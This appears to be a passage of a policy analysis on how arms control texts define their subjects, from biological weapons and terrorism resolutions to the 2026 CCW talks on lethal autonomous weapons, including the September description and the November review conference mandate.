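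The convention still has value. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, points out that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many commentators feared, and gives the treaty much of the credit. Other causes may have contributed, since germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield. But governments that once boasted of new weapons now deny having biological ones, so the prohibition has at least removed any claim that biological weapons are legitimate.

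### Terrorism: an order without a definition

Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1373, which binds all UN members. It requires states to punish the financing of terrorist acts, freeze the assets of those who commit them, deny them safe haven, and make terrorist acts serious crimes in national law. States had 90 days to report to a new committee on the steps they had taken.

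The Council could move this fast because it did not try to define terrorism, which governments had argued over for decades. Britain's ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, who became the committee's first chair, told the General Assembly that "what looks, smells and kills like terrorism is terrorism". That may be adequate for an attack on an office tower, but legislatures writing criminal laws need a more precise definition, and each had to supply its own.

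Human Rights Watch counted more than 140 countries that passed or revised counterterrorism laws in the following decade. The laws varied widely. Australia, which had almost no national terrorism offences before 2001, excluded protests and strikes that are not intended to endanger people. In 2014, Saudi Arabia's interior ministry issued regulations that treated "calling for atheist thought" as terrorism. An Ethiopian court used a 2009 law to sentence the journalist Eskinder Nega to 18 years in prison.

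It is hard to say how much of this the resolution caused. Governments that imprison critics did so before 2001, under other laws. The Council added a binding duty to legislate and a committee that asked for results, and it gave governments a respectable reason to pass laws they may have wanted anyway. In 2005 Martin Scheinin, the UN's first special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, warned that demanding action against terrorism without defining it invited deliberate misuse of the term.

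The Council did describe terrorism in resolution 1566 of October 2004, a month after gunmen seized a school in Beslan, Russia. An act must meet three conditions to fit the description. The person must intend to kill, seriously injure or take hostages. The purpose must be to spread terror, intimidate a population, or compel a government or international organisation to do something. The act must also be an offence under one of the international treaties on terrorism.

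Hijacking a full airliner to force a government to free prisoners meets all three parts of the description, while calling for atheism meets none. If resolution 1373 had included this description, states would have found it much harder to present prosecuting a journalist as compliance. But the Council put the description in a later resolution, which says that no political or religious cause justifies such acts and "calls upon" states to prevent and punish them. In resolution 1373, the Council "decides" that states "shall" act. The binding order and the careful description therefore remain in separate texts, and states did not have to rewrite the laws they had already passed.

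### Why states could agree on hijacking

States have agreed on many treaties covering particular acts of terrorism. The 1970 hijacking convention applies to anyone who unlawfully takes control of an aircraft in flight by force or threats. Under its original text, an aircraft is in flight from the moment its outside doors close after boarding until one opens to let passengers off. A prosecutor does not have to prove a political motive or use the word "terrorism". A party that finds a suspected hijacker on its territory must extradite the suspect or submit the case to its own prosecutors.

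The terrorist bombings convention of 1997 works in a similar way. It covers people who intentionally set off a lethal device in a public place, a government building, a transport system or other infrastructure, intending to kill, seriously injure or cause major destruction. Governments of all kinds feared such attacks on their own airlines and cities, so each gained from the others' promise to prosecute. The treaties also leave out most of what governments do themselves. The hijacking convention does not apply to military, customs or police aircraft, and the bombings convention excludes armed forces in a conflict when IHL governs their actions.

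A comprehensive convention on terrorism must specify whose violence it covers. India proposed one in 1996, and detailed talks began in 2000. Within two years delegates had largely agreed on how to describe the offence, but they could not agree on the exclusions. One text exempted the activities of "armed forces" during an armed conflict. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of mostly Muslim-majority states, wanted to exempt the "parties" to a conflict, including in situations of foreign occupation.

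If a member of an armed group bombed an occupying army's barracks, a convention that used the word "parties" would leave the case to IHL. If it used "armed forces" instead, the bomber might be a terrorist, while a soldier who shelled the group's camp would not be. Delegations had Palestinians and Kashmiris in mind, so any choice of words looked like taking sides in a current conflict. The same disagreement arose over the bombings convention in 2002, when Pakistan joined and declared that the treaty did not apply to struggles for self-determination. Several governments objected, but the treaty was already in force.

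The stalemate is therefore mainly about what the treaty should exclude, and two other treaties support this interpretation. In 1937 the League of Nations adopted a convention that defined terrorism, but only India ratified it, and it never took effect. By contrast, nearly all states have joined the 1999 convention on terrorist financing, which describes terrorism in general terms as an act intended to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or compel a government. States could accept this description in a treaty about financing, but not in one that might label a whole armed movement as terrorist.

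### Where the argument goes when the definition is missing

Leaving out a definition did little harm in the nuclear treaties because governments already recognised what a nuclear weapon was. Terrorism and biological weapons raise many more doubtful cases, even though some acts, such as blowing up a bus full of commuters, are clearly terrorism. A rule has to work in the doubtful cases too, so inspectors, prosecutors and judges must settle the questions that negotiators left open.

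Who benefits from an incomplete definition depends on whom the rule restrains. The BWC restrains governments, so a government with a suspicious laboratory can use the uncertainty to defend itself, and there is no inspection body to contradict it. Resolution 1373 requires governments to restrain other people, so the uncertainty lets them punish more conduct than the Council intended, much as the definition of "serious crime" does in the cybercrime convention. Both rules are binding, but that does not settle what a government must do in borderline cases.

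## Autonomous weapons: the description agreed in Geneva in September 2026

In September 2026 the parties to the CCW agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). These are, roughly, weapons that can find and attack a target without a person choosing it. The parties had not decided whether to make any binding rule about them. By contrast, the Biological Weapons Convention and Security Council resolution 1373 bind states without fully describing what they cover.

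The description is in paragraph 25 of a report by the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). All 128 parties to the convention agreed to the text, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). They include China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States, none of which has joined the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. A year earlier, in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Liu named the definition and human control as key disagreements and warned that the Group might not reach consensus.

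### How the text developed

The CCW's parties decided in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on LAWS, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. In 2023 they gave the GGE a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Group could therefore draft the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

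The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, revised a draft known as the rolling text after each round of talks. *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, a list by the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, includes versions from November 2024 to September 2025. Two more followed in December 2025 and June 2026, and the chair put the June version into his draft of the final report. On the last evening, Friday 4 September, he stopped the clock, a procedure that lets a meeting run past midnight and still officially end on time.

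The authoritative wording is in the final report, which UNODA lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The wording discussed here comes from the December 2025 version, drafts that delegations read aloud in the final week, and understandings that the chair recorded a few hours before adoption. The adopted paragraph may differ in places. Delegations' statements come from UN transcripts, which software produces from the audio and are not official records.

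In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, a LAWS is a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. The combination "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Three clauses follow:

- A: a system still counts if a human operator sets the parameters of the target.
- B: a system still counts if an army can use it without killing anyone, for example to destroy objects.
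- C: states may change the description later and may exclude certain types of system.

By August 2026, clause A had a second sentence, which excluded systems for which a person had determined the specific target or group of targets. Norway called the new version a marked step back.

### Whether the weapon has to kill

The GGE's mandate concerns "lethal" systems, but IHL has no category of lethal weapons. An army can use the same drone to kill a driver, wound him or wreck his empty truck. Varella (2025) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* that delegations argued over the word in September 2025. In December the chair removed a definition of "lethal", according to Acheson (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

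When the final session opened on 31 August 2026, five states wanted to restore lethality to the description (transcript in United Nations, 2026). The United States, India and Israel asked for the words "with lethal force" after "engage a target". Russia preferred "causing death to a person", and China wanted to specify that LAWS are designed to kill people and capable of doing so. These tests could give different results for a munition that destroys an unstaffed radar. It fails the Russian test because nobody has died, and it probably fails the Chinese one because its makers designed it to destroy equipment. It could pass the American test if the warhead was powerful enough to kill.

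Russia argued that without such words the description would cover attacks that damaged only infrastructure, which it thought went beyond the mandate. France, Norway, Austria and Switzerland opposed the additions. Norway objected that nobody could tell whether a weapon was a LAWS until someone had fired it and seen the result. This objection is strong because rules on testing and training have to apply before a weapon is first fired.

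The chair treated the opening sentence and clause B as a package. On 4 September he recorded that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, "including the manner of engagement", according to the United Nations transcript of the meeting. This suggests that a phrase about lethal force was added to the opening sentence. If so, the test is whether a system could kill, and a drone that has only ever destroyed radars may still fit the description.

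### Two meanings of "identify"

In one sense, a weapon "identifies" a tank when its sensors detect an object that matches a stored profile. In a stricter sense, it identifies a tank only if it correctly determines that the object is a tank and not, for example, a tractor.

South Africa proposed the words "positively identify", hoping to build certainty and reliability into the description. Norway sympathised but pointed out that the change would have the opposite effect, because a weapon too crude to distinguish a tank from a tractor would fall outside the description, although it is more worrying than an accurate one. Norway wanted reliable identification to be a requirement for LAWS, not part of the description. When the chair recorded the understandings on 4 September, he referred to objects that a system identifies, selects and engages, without the word "positively".

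States also disagreed about whether a system had to perform all three functions. Under earlier drafts, a weapon could qualify without identifying targets. Acheson notes that the December text restored "identify", this time as a requirement alongside the other two functions. Italy supported requiring autonomy in all three. Norway called its acceptance of this "a big concession".

Suppose an operator marks twenty vehicles on a screen and a drone decides which of them to strike, and when. Under the early drafts, the drone could count as a LAWS because it selects and engages targets. Under the December list, its owner could argue that it was not a LAWS because a person had identified the targets. Clause A was meant to limit this defence, and Norway accepted the cumulative list because of it. But the second sentence added in 2026 excludes the drone from the description again, because the operator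 has determined a specific group of targets.

### What a system can do, and what it was designed to do

India, Israel and China wanted the description to refer to what a system was designed to do. Israel argued that legal definitions of weapons usually depend on design because design shows the intended use, and that states had already accepted such wording in CCW protocols. India said its preference was not a red line. It also distinguished "designed to" from "primarily designed to", a phrase in the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons that it said had led to disagreement.

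Switzerland replied that a design test would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose. Norway added that design intent is hard to prove, and that engineers design most weapons to produce a physical effect rather than specifically to kill. The chair joked that the protocol with the "designed to" wording was not his favourite.

He settled the point by recording an understanding that the characterization does not depend on what a system was designed for or on its primary function. The Group had considered proposals to use each as a criterion but had not adopted them. A manufacturer therefore cannot exclude an armed drone from the description by calling it a surveillance aircraft. The test is still not easy to apply, because the capability may lie in software that an update can add or remove.

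Delegations also disagreed about what counts as part of a system. Russia wanted the description to cover weapons whose sensors, command equipment and attacking parts are in separate units. Israel feared that "functionally integrated" would bring in sources of information that are not part of the weapon. The United States also disliked the phrase and proposed referring to components "whose integrated functions enable the system" to perform the three tasks. India said it could consider that wording, but worried that rules on components would hamper civilian research, since most of the technology also has peaceful uses.

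### "Specific group of targets"

A soldier always decides something before an autonomous attack, even if only where and when to launch the weapon. So the Group had to specify how much a person must decide for a weapon not to count as autonomous.

The August draft dealt with human choice of targets in two sentences. Under the first, a system still counts as an autonomous weapon if a human being has determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. Under the second, it does not count as one if the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets".

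A commander who sends a munition to destroy tanks anywhere in a valley over the next six hours could say that he has determined a group of targets, the tanks in that valley. Pakistan pointed out that armies normally determine groups by their characteristics, so the second sentence of the description could undo the first and exclude the weapons that had led to the talks. It preferred an earlier wording, "the specific target or targets", which did not mention groups.

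The ICRC wanted to keep groups but change the word order to "group of specific targets", so that each object in the group had to be specific. Austria, Brazil, Norway and Switzerland agreed. The chair thought this order would treat every member as an individual target and make the word "group" superfluous. Canada and Sweden supported the chair's order, and the United States and Israel said they could accept it. Russia's position was less clear, because in the transcript it accepted the chair's order and rejected the ICRC's, but Brazil counted Russia as being on its side.

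Other states objected that the description might cover too much. China wanted to delete the first sentence because it might include missiles that people already control. Israel thought that "a set of potential targets" could describe a person choosing what to hit, and asked for "a set of characteristics of potential targets" instead.

The chair kept his word order, but his recorded understandings gave Pakistan and the ICRC much of what they wanted. He said that a specific group is one the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they name only a category or class and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the system still counts as a LAWS. The description therefore covers the munition searching for tanks in the valley, but not munitions sent against a column of eight tanks that the commander has seen.

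No delegation objected when the chair read out this explanation. Only Türkiye spoke, saying that it would not discuss paragraph 25. However, the explanation is not part of the paragraph. If states later copy the paragraph's wording into a treaty, a court might consult the explanation as preparatory work, but a government that prefers the narrower reading could argue that the parties never wrote the explanation into the text. Norway had already described the relation between the two sentences as constructive ambiguity, to be dealt with in future work.

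Brazil raised a problem that the chair's explanation does not solve. A fire-and-forget missile reaches its target soon after launch, so the person who fired it knows roughly what the surroundings will be. A loitering munition may search for one chosen vehicle for hours or days, and by the time it strikes, the vehicle may be parked outside a school. Brazil proposed excluding a system only if personnel had also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Switzerland supported this, and Norway and Peru showed interest. The chair did not mention time or circumstances on 4 September, so a munition that searches for a chosen target for a long time probably falls outside the description.

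The second sentence also makes the category depend on how an army uses a weapon. The same munition can be a LAWS when its crew sends it to attack any tank, but not when they assign it one particular tank. This may be workable for rules on how to conduct an attack, but it would be a poor basis for rules on production or stockpiles, because an inspector could not classify the munition by examining it.

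### The case for a provisional description

Clause C allows states to revise all of this. The December version mentioned only that certain types of system might be excluded, but by August delegations were describing a clause that also allowed types to be included.

France gave the fullest defence of a broad text. It said that the description shows which systems a future instrument might cover, not whether to prohibit or restrict them, and should therefore be technology-neutral and able to evolve. Pakistan argued similarly that no arms control instrument in the CCW had begun with a perfect description of its subject. The chair warned delegations not to lose a good text by seeking a better one.

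Norway accepted the compromise but doubted that it would be easy to widen later. It thought states could add exceptions once they knew the rules, but would find it hard to widen a limit they had already set. The consensus rule could keep provisional wording in place for a long time, which supports Norway's concern.

### Five systems under three wordings

The table applies the December text, China's proposal and the September understandings to five typical systems. The results follow from the wording and are not decisions of the Group.

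| System | December 2025 | China's proposal: designed to kill people and able to | September 2026, as the chair explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that searches an area for radars and dives on one | Inside | Outside (contestable) | Inside, unless personnel chose the particular radar |
| Ship's close-in gun in automatic mode, firing at incoming missiles | Inside | Outside | Inside (contestable) |
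| Anti-vehicle mine | Contestable | Outside (contestable) | Contestable |
| Missile that a pilot has locked on to an enemy aircraft | Outside (contestable) | Outside | Outside |
| Software that recommends targets to an officer | Outside | Outside | Outside (contestable if linked to a weapon) |

China's proposal makes the largest difference. A government could say that it had designed the first three systems to destroy radars, missiles and vehicles rather than people. That claim could be disputed for the radar-hunting munition, because its designers know that a radar usually has a crew.

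The ship's gun seems to meet the September description, because a crew that switches on the automatic mode has not chosen any particular missile, and the gun selects and fires at the missiles itself. But a captain who sees four missiles approaching and then switches it on could say she had determined a specific group. Norway noted that some delegations wanted to exclude such guns as far as possible. It thought including them would do no harm, since they raise few concerns about human control.

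Whether the description covers a mine depends on the meaning of "identify". A pressure fuze reacts to weight and cannot distinguish a tank from a loaded bus, so it identifies its target only in a very loose sense. The description more plausibly covers a mine that compares engine noise with stored recordings. China also argued that the talks should leave out long-established weapons that international law already regulates, which would exclude both types of mine.

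The second sentence of clause A now expressly excludes a missile that a pilot has locked on to an aircraft, because the pilot has determined the specific target. The December version only implied this exclusion, so the missile's owner had to argue that the pilot did the identifying and selecting, even though the missile's own sensor keeps tracking the target after launch.

Software that recommends targets does not engage them. France said that the description does not apply if a human does the targeting instead of the system. The description could apply if an army linked the software to a gun that fired unless an officer objected within a few seconds, because the combination might perform all three functions. Under this wording, an officer who approves each recommendation after barely looking at it has still determined the target.

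### "Shall", "should" and a deleted paragraph

The December text also contained rules and measures for LAWS, and states weakened several of them before adoption. Under one paragraph, states "shall refrain from" making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot be used in compliance with IHL, but they could keep the minimum needed for training and developing countermeasures.

The chair removed this paragraph on 3 September. In the United Nations (2026) transcript, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia said it would have liked the text to address transfers and the risk of weapons ending up in the wrong hands.

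The verb may not be the whole explanation, since "must" remained in several other paragraphs and could have worked here too. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version also lost its references to design and development. Together, these cuts leave a text mainly about the use of weapons, though it still includes legal reviews of them. Governments that make or export autonomous systems had an obvious interest in that result.

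Human Rights Watch lists other language that was narrowed or dropped, and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. Earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole, but the final text refers only to IHL, a change Türkiye had argued for. The final text also no longer mentions ethical considerations, or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of systems.

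The last four terms had a practical purpose. If a system is traceable, for example, investigators can reconstruct after a strike why it attacked a particular vehicle. Before the session, ICRC (2026) had argued that these requirements belonged with the prohibition on using LAWS whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. In its view, the two together put IHL's ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. On 3 September the chair was apparently still trying to save the terms by adding explanations. According to his later summary in the United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting, the remaining requirement is that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of LAWS. A government could meet that requirement with good testing and training, without necessarily keeping records of how a system chose its targets.

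The ICRC also failed to obtain a rule limiting LAWS to military objectives "by nature". A tank is military by nature, whereas a house becomes a military objective only if, say, soldiers fire from it. A sensor can recognise a tank by its shape, but the house may look the same before and after the soldiers arrive. In December the draft advised states to restrict LAWS to "military objects", a vaguer phrase that might include the house. In August 2026 the ICRC still listed the stricter limit among the rules states would have to add to any binding instrument.

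### Control and human judgment

The December draft stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to keep the use and effects of LAWS lawful. The term "context-appropriate" allowed human supervision to vary with the situation. For example, a ship's gun firing over open sea needs less supervision than a drone over a city.

By September delegations were using a different phrase, "control and human judgment", without the adjective. Most of the idea probably remained. INHR, an observer organisation, said that the August draft still made the appropriate level depend on the operational context and the weapon's characteristics.

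The new word order may matter more, because "human" can describe both nouns in "human judgement and control" but only the second in "control and human judgment". Britain said it preferred the new order because people exercise judgment while states put measures of control in place. On that reading, an electronic boundary that a drone cannot cross counts as control, even if nobody is watching the drone. Türkiye welcomed the chair's recognition that control may be direct or indirect. The African Group, by contrast, wanted human judgment to come first and to inform the exercise of control.

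The measures attached to the phrase give it more content. In the December version, states should:

- keep LAWS under a responsible chain of command;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission;
- make sure that they can deactivate a system in time, or that it can disable itself.

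Under the third measure, a munition launched to attack tanks could not add lorries to its targets by itself in flight. Türkiye recorded its understanding that this does not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a human has already authorised.

### Türkiye's reading of "must"

Several paragraphs of the final text use "must", which normally expresses a duty. Before adoption, Türkiye put on record its understanding that each "must" reflects existing obligations and applies to a state only as far as that state's own obligations go.

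Türkiye had in mind Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and requires parties to review the legality of new weapons. The sentence "states must conduct legal reviews" repeats a duty that parties to the protocol already have. Türkiye has not joined, so on its own reading the sentence may not require it to do anything.

Türkiye added that in accepting the text it did not recognize any of these formulations as settled customary law. Other governments may read the text differently, but they could hardly cite Türkiye's agreement as evidence of a customary rule.

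On 31 August the chair reminded delegations that they were not making a legally binding instrument, and that some passages referred to existing law. France likewise told the Group that the text was not a treaty. Both used the point to encourage flexibility, since a government risks less by accepting a "must" that does not bind it. For the same reason, the text's strong verbs add no new limit on what states may do.

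### Agreement on the weapon, disagreement on the rules

Many critics consider the lack of a ban on systems that attack people the text's most important omission. ICRC (2026) calls for any binding instrument to prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". Sri Lanka and the Holy See asked for similar prohibitions, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots called the August elements a bare minimum. Paragraph 25 covers a sentry gun that fires at anyone who crosses a line. The text forbids using such a gun unlawfully, for example against civilians, but has no separate ban on machines that select people as targets.

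At the preparatory meeting the following week, Austria said the outcome was well below its expectations and complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Even so, it called the common understanding "no minor feat" and wanted to use it as the basis for negotiating a protocol. After the March session, Varella (2026) had warned in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* against deleting paragraphs to reach consensus.

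Russia welcomed the report at the same meeting and hoped that the review conference in November would endorse it. It then said it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions on LAWS, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. Türkiye had also joined the consensus while repeating that the work should not become a step towards a legally binding instrument.

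Russia and Türkiye had therefore accepted a description of the weapon without accepting that any new rule should follow from it. The lack of a definition may have delayed the talks, but it was not why the two governments did not support a treaty. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that in November the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

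## Autonomous weapons: the mandate and the word "negotiate"

The CCW's parties agreed on a description of autonomous weapons in September 2026, then decided what to do with it at the convention's Seventh Review Conference. The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended before dawn on 21 November. Most states wanted to negotiate a treaty, but the United States opposed one and Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". The parties instead gave the Group of Governmental Experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and left the instrument's legal status open.

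### Four mandates

The talks began under a 2013 mandate "to discuss" questions about the technology (quoted in Digital Watch). In 2016 the parties replaced the informal meetings with the GGE, and they have rewritten its task three times since. Human Rights Watch (2021) quotes the 2021 wording, a United Nations report (2025) gives the 2023 wording, and Løvold gives the 2026 wording.

| Year | Verb | Object | Time allowed |
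|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Explore | Options, with possible recommendations | No date for a final text |
| 2021 | "consider" and "elaborate" | Proposals and "possible measures" | Ten days of meetings in 2022 |
| 2023 | "consider and formulate" | "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" | Until 2026 |
| 2026 | "elaborate" | "an instrument" | Until 2028 |

The 2021 mandate already used the verb "elaborate". The parties returned to it in 2026 but gave it a more definite object.

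"Possible measures" was a very broad term. In 2021 the United States wanted to spend two years on a code of conduct, and Portugal suggested a compendium of how existing IHL applies. The Group could have produced either, or nothing, and still have done what the parties asked. Most states at that conference had wanted a treaty mandate, but Human Rights Watch reported that Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing one. Switzerland (2021), speaking for itself and fifteen other states, including Germany, Brazil and Mexico, said that the Group's latest round of work had "disappointed us deeply".

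The 2023 mandate required the experts to write elements of an agreement but left its legal status open. The parties did not decide that year whether the elements would ever become an agreement. The chair later called the mandate "a carefully crafted formula" in a speech published by the Government of the Netherlands.

The parties have now decided that the Group should try to produce an instrument. According to Anews, the instrument is to deal with how IHL applies to autonomous weapons and how states implement that law, alongside other possible measures. The Group must also recommend in 2028 what legal form the instrument should take, a question the parties told it in 2023 not to prejudge. One possibility is a binding protocol to the CCW. But the Group works by consensus, so it may not be able to agree on a recommendation.

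The verb "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. The General Assembly used it in 2019 when it set up the committee that drafted the cybercrime convention, but it also specified that the committee would produce a convention. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons probably lost more by giving up the word "protocol" than by giving up "negotiate".

### The proposals before the conference

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted states to negotiate and conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. He and the president of the ICRC jointly appealed to governments in October 2023 and August 2026. In the second appeal, quoted in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, they said the review conference "offers the clearest path available" to binding rules. By the time the conference opened, six weeks before his deadline, Guterres was asking states only to "move towards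 negotiating" a treaty.

In early October, seven states from different regions proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Brazil, Austria and New Zealand were among them, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee dealing with the mandate, circulated a proposal with a slower schedule. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that it allowed 15 days of negotiations a year in 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end.

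The United States proposed non-binding guidelines that would take five years to draft, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Russia also preferred voluntary guidelines, and both governments had said they wanted "discussions" instead of negotiations. They therefore disagreed with supporters of a treaty about whether the text should be binding and how long drafting should take, as well as about the word "negotiate". Some supporters of a treaty wanted to go faster than Schialer did. The campaign Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year deadline and said states should reject a mandate for anything less than a protocol.

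### Five days in Geneva

On the first morning, Russia objected to the role of observers, who included the European Union and civil society organisations. *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes an objection to observers taking part in the debate. The German agency DPA, cited by IBTimes UK, reported a narrower demand that they speak only at the end of the session, and added that no other state supported it. The conference could not adopt its agenda without Russia's agreement. Its president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, sent delegations into informal consultations, and six hours later he was still looking for a solution.

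Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Russia's representative promised Thöni "full, positive and constructive support". Because of the objection, much of the week's work took place in meetings closed to observers. The conference also did not carry out its usual review of how states apply the convention and its existing protocols.

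It was clear by midweek that a majority supported a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count. About a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted just over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. The two counts measure slightly different things, but support had probably grown since August.

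It did not protect the draft. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a fund that supports a treaty, followed the changes to the main sentence:

| When | Verb | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "negotiate", or "consider and formulate" | "protocol", or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations | "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Still disputed | A protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
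| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate" | "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate" | "an instrument" |

Delegates did not know what a "framework protocol" would be, since the CCW is already a framework, with five protocols on particular weapons. HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, a rewritten AFP report, says the draft would essentially have codified the IHL that already applies to these weapons and looked for ways to implement it. States would have developed further rules only "where appropriate". Such a protocol could have been legally binding without forbidding anything new.

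Supporters of a treaty had therefore already given up much of its content by Friday afternoon, apparently to keep the binding form, and overnight they gave that up too. At about 2:00 a.m. they briefly regained some content with the words "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia objected to those words and to "negotiate", and both had been removed by 3:30.

Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. On the last evening, delegates gathered around the Russian representative, and fifteen of them later held whispered talks. One diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, answered that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia.

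Other reports give the United States a larger role. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss news summary that lists it among the opponents of a treaty mandate. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (CNA, 2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel. These accounts are compatible if several governments opposed a commitment to binding rules but only Russia held out against the word "negotiate". The United States could then let Russia take most of the blame for a text that suited both.

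Thöni confirmed that some delegations had objected to "negotiate". Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that "develop" replaced it, probably a translation of the French *élaborer*. Thöni also said the new talks would clarify which weapons can be prohibited under IHL and which can only be regulated. The talks could therefore still cover prohibitions, even though the mandate no longer contains the phrase.

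In Løvold's account of the drafts, delegations argued about the verb in the mandate, what the mandate should produce and whether there should be new rules, but not about the September description of the weapon.

### What the General Assembly asked for

The General Assembly has taken up autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Atlas of Wars reported the First Committee's adoption of the first resolution that November, which stressed an "urgent need" to address the problem. The requests have become more demanding each year:

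| Year | Main request | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Collect states' views and report on them | The Secretary-General |
| 2024 | Hold informal consultations in 2025 | UN members |
| 2025 | "work towards completing the set of elements", "with a view to future negotiation" | CCW parties |
| 2026 | "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | CCW parties |

Switzerland (2024), a lead sponsor of the 2023 resolution, quotes the resolution's request for a report. In May 2025, 96 states attended the consultations. The source for the 2025 wording is Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The group called the text a "modest approach" and regretted that it did not ask for immediate negotiations. A year later the sponsors asked for negotiations but still left out the words "legally binding".

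The stronger request did not reduce support for the text. In the First Committee, the 2025 text passed by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the 2026 text by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. Eight more states voted in 2026, and the share in favour was about 92% in both years. These are committee votes. The full Assembly votes separately, usually in December, and a different number of states may take part.

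The five opponents on 29 October 2026 were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. China abstained, as did Iran and Saudi Arabia. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations describes China's position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed China among the states that wanted new law, but China wanted it only against the use of autonomous weapons. India, one of the four states blamed for blocking negotiations in 2021, was not among the five opponents in 2026.

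A doubtful government could easily support the 2026 text, because a vote in favour did not commit it to a binding treaty and the text sent the matter to the CCW, where any party could still block a result. The 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counted three weeks later may be a better measure of support for binding rules. That count is not strictly comparable with the vote, since the vote was recorded and open to all UN members, while the count is a campaign's reading of statements at a CCW meeting. But it is 65 lower, which suggests that a resolution calling for a "legally binding" instrument would have had fewer votes.

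After the conference, the ICRC urged states to deliver on the call by 163 states "to negotiate an instrument". Russia and the United States had voted against that call. Three weeks later, both were in a forum that could not act without them.

### The case that the compromise was worth having

Supporters of the outcome point out that it is the first CCW mandate to produce a whole instrument on autonomous weapons, and that it has a date. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it fell short of what Guterres had wanted. The Swiss foreign ministry, in a press release that Ziegler reproduces, described it as a mandate to begin drafting an instrument "aimed at regulating the use" of these weapons.

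Meyer made the practical argument to journalists, saying that "some countries have the power, some countries have the majority". Rules on autonomous weapons will do little to limit the largest arsenals unless the states with those arsenals take part. If the conference had ended without a mandate, the Group's work would have stopped, and Russia, the United States and Israel would have had no formal obligation to keep discussing the subject in the CCW. Meyer said that leaving with empty hands would be terrible for the world.

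The opponents of a treaty also made concessions. The American plan would have taken five years and could have produced only guidelines, but the parties agreed on two years and left a protocol possible. Russia, which reportedly arrived without permission to negotiate anything, accepted work on an instrument.

These concessions are real but commit governments to little. A government can miss a deadline without penalty, and it can take part in drafting an instrument for two years and then refuse to make it binding. Russia and the United States have attended the CCW's talks since they began without accepting a new limit on these weapons, so their continued presence is weak evidence that they will accept one by 2028. If either government had agreed to a presumption that the result would be a protocol, that would be stronger evidence. Delegations were still considering that wording on Friday night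 but did not adopt it.

### The case that it bought delay

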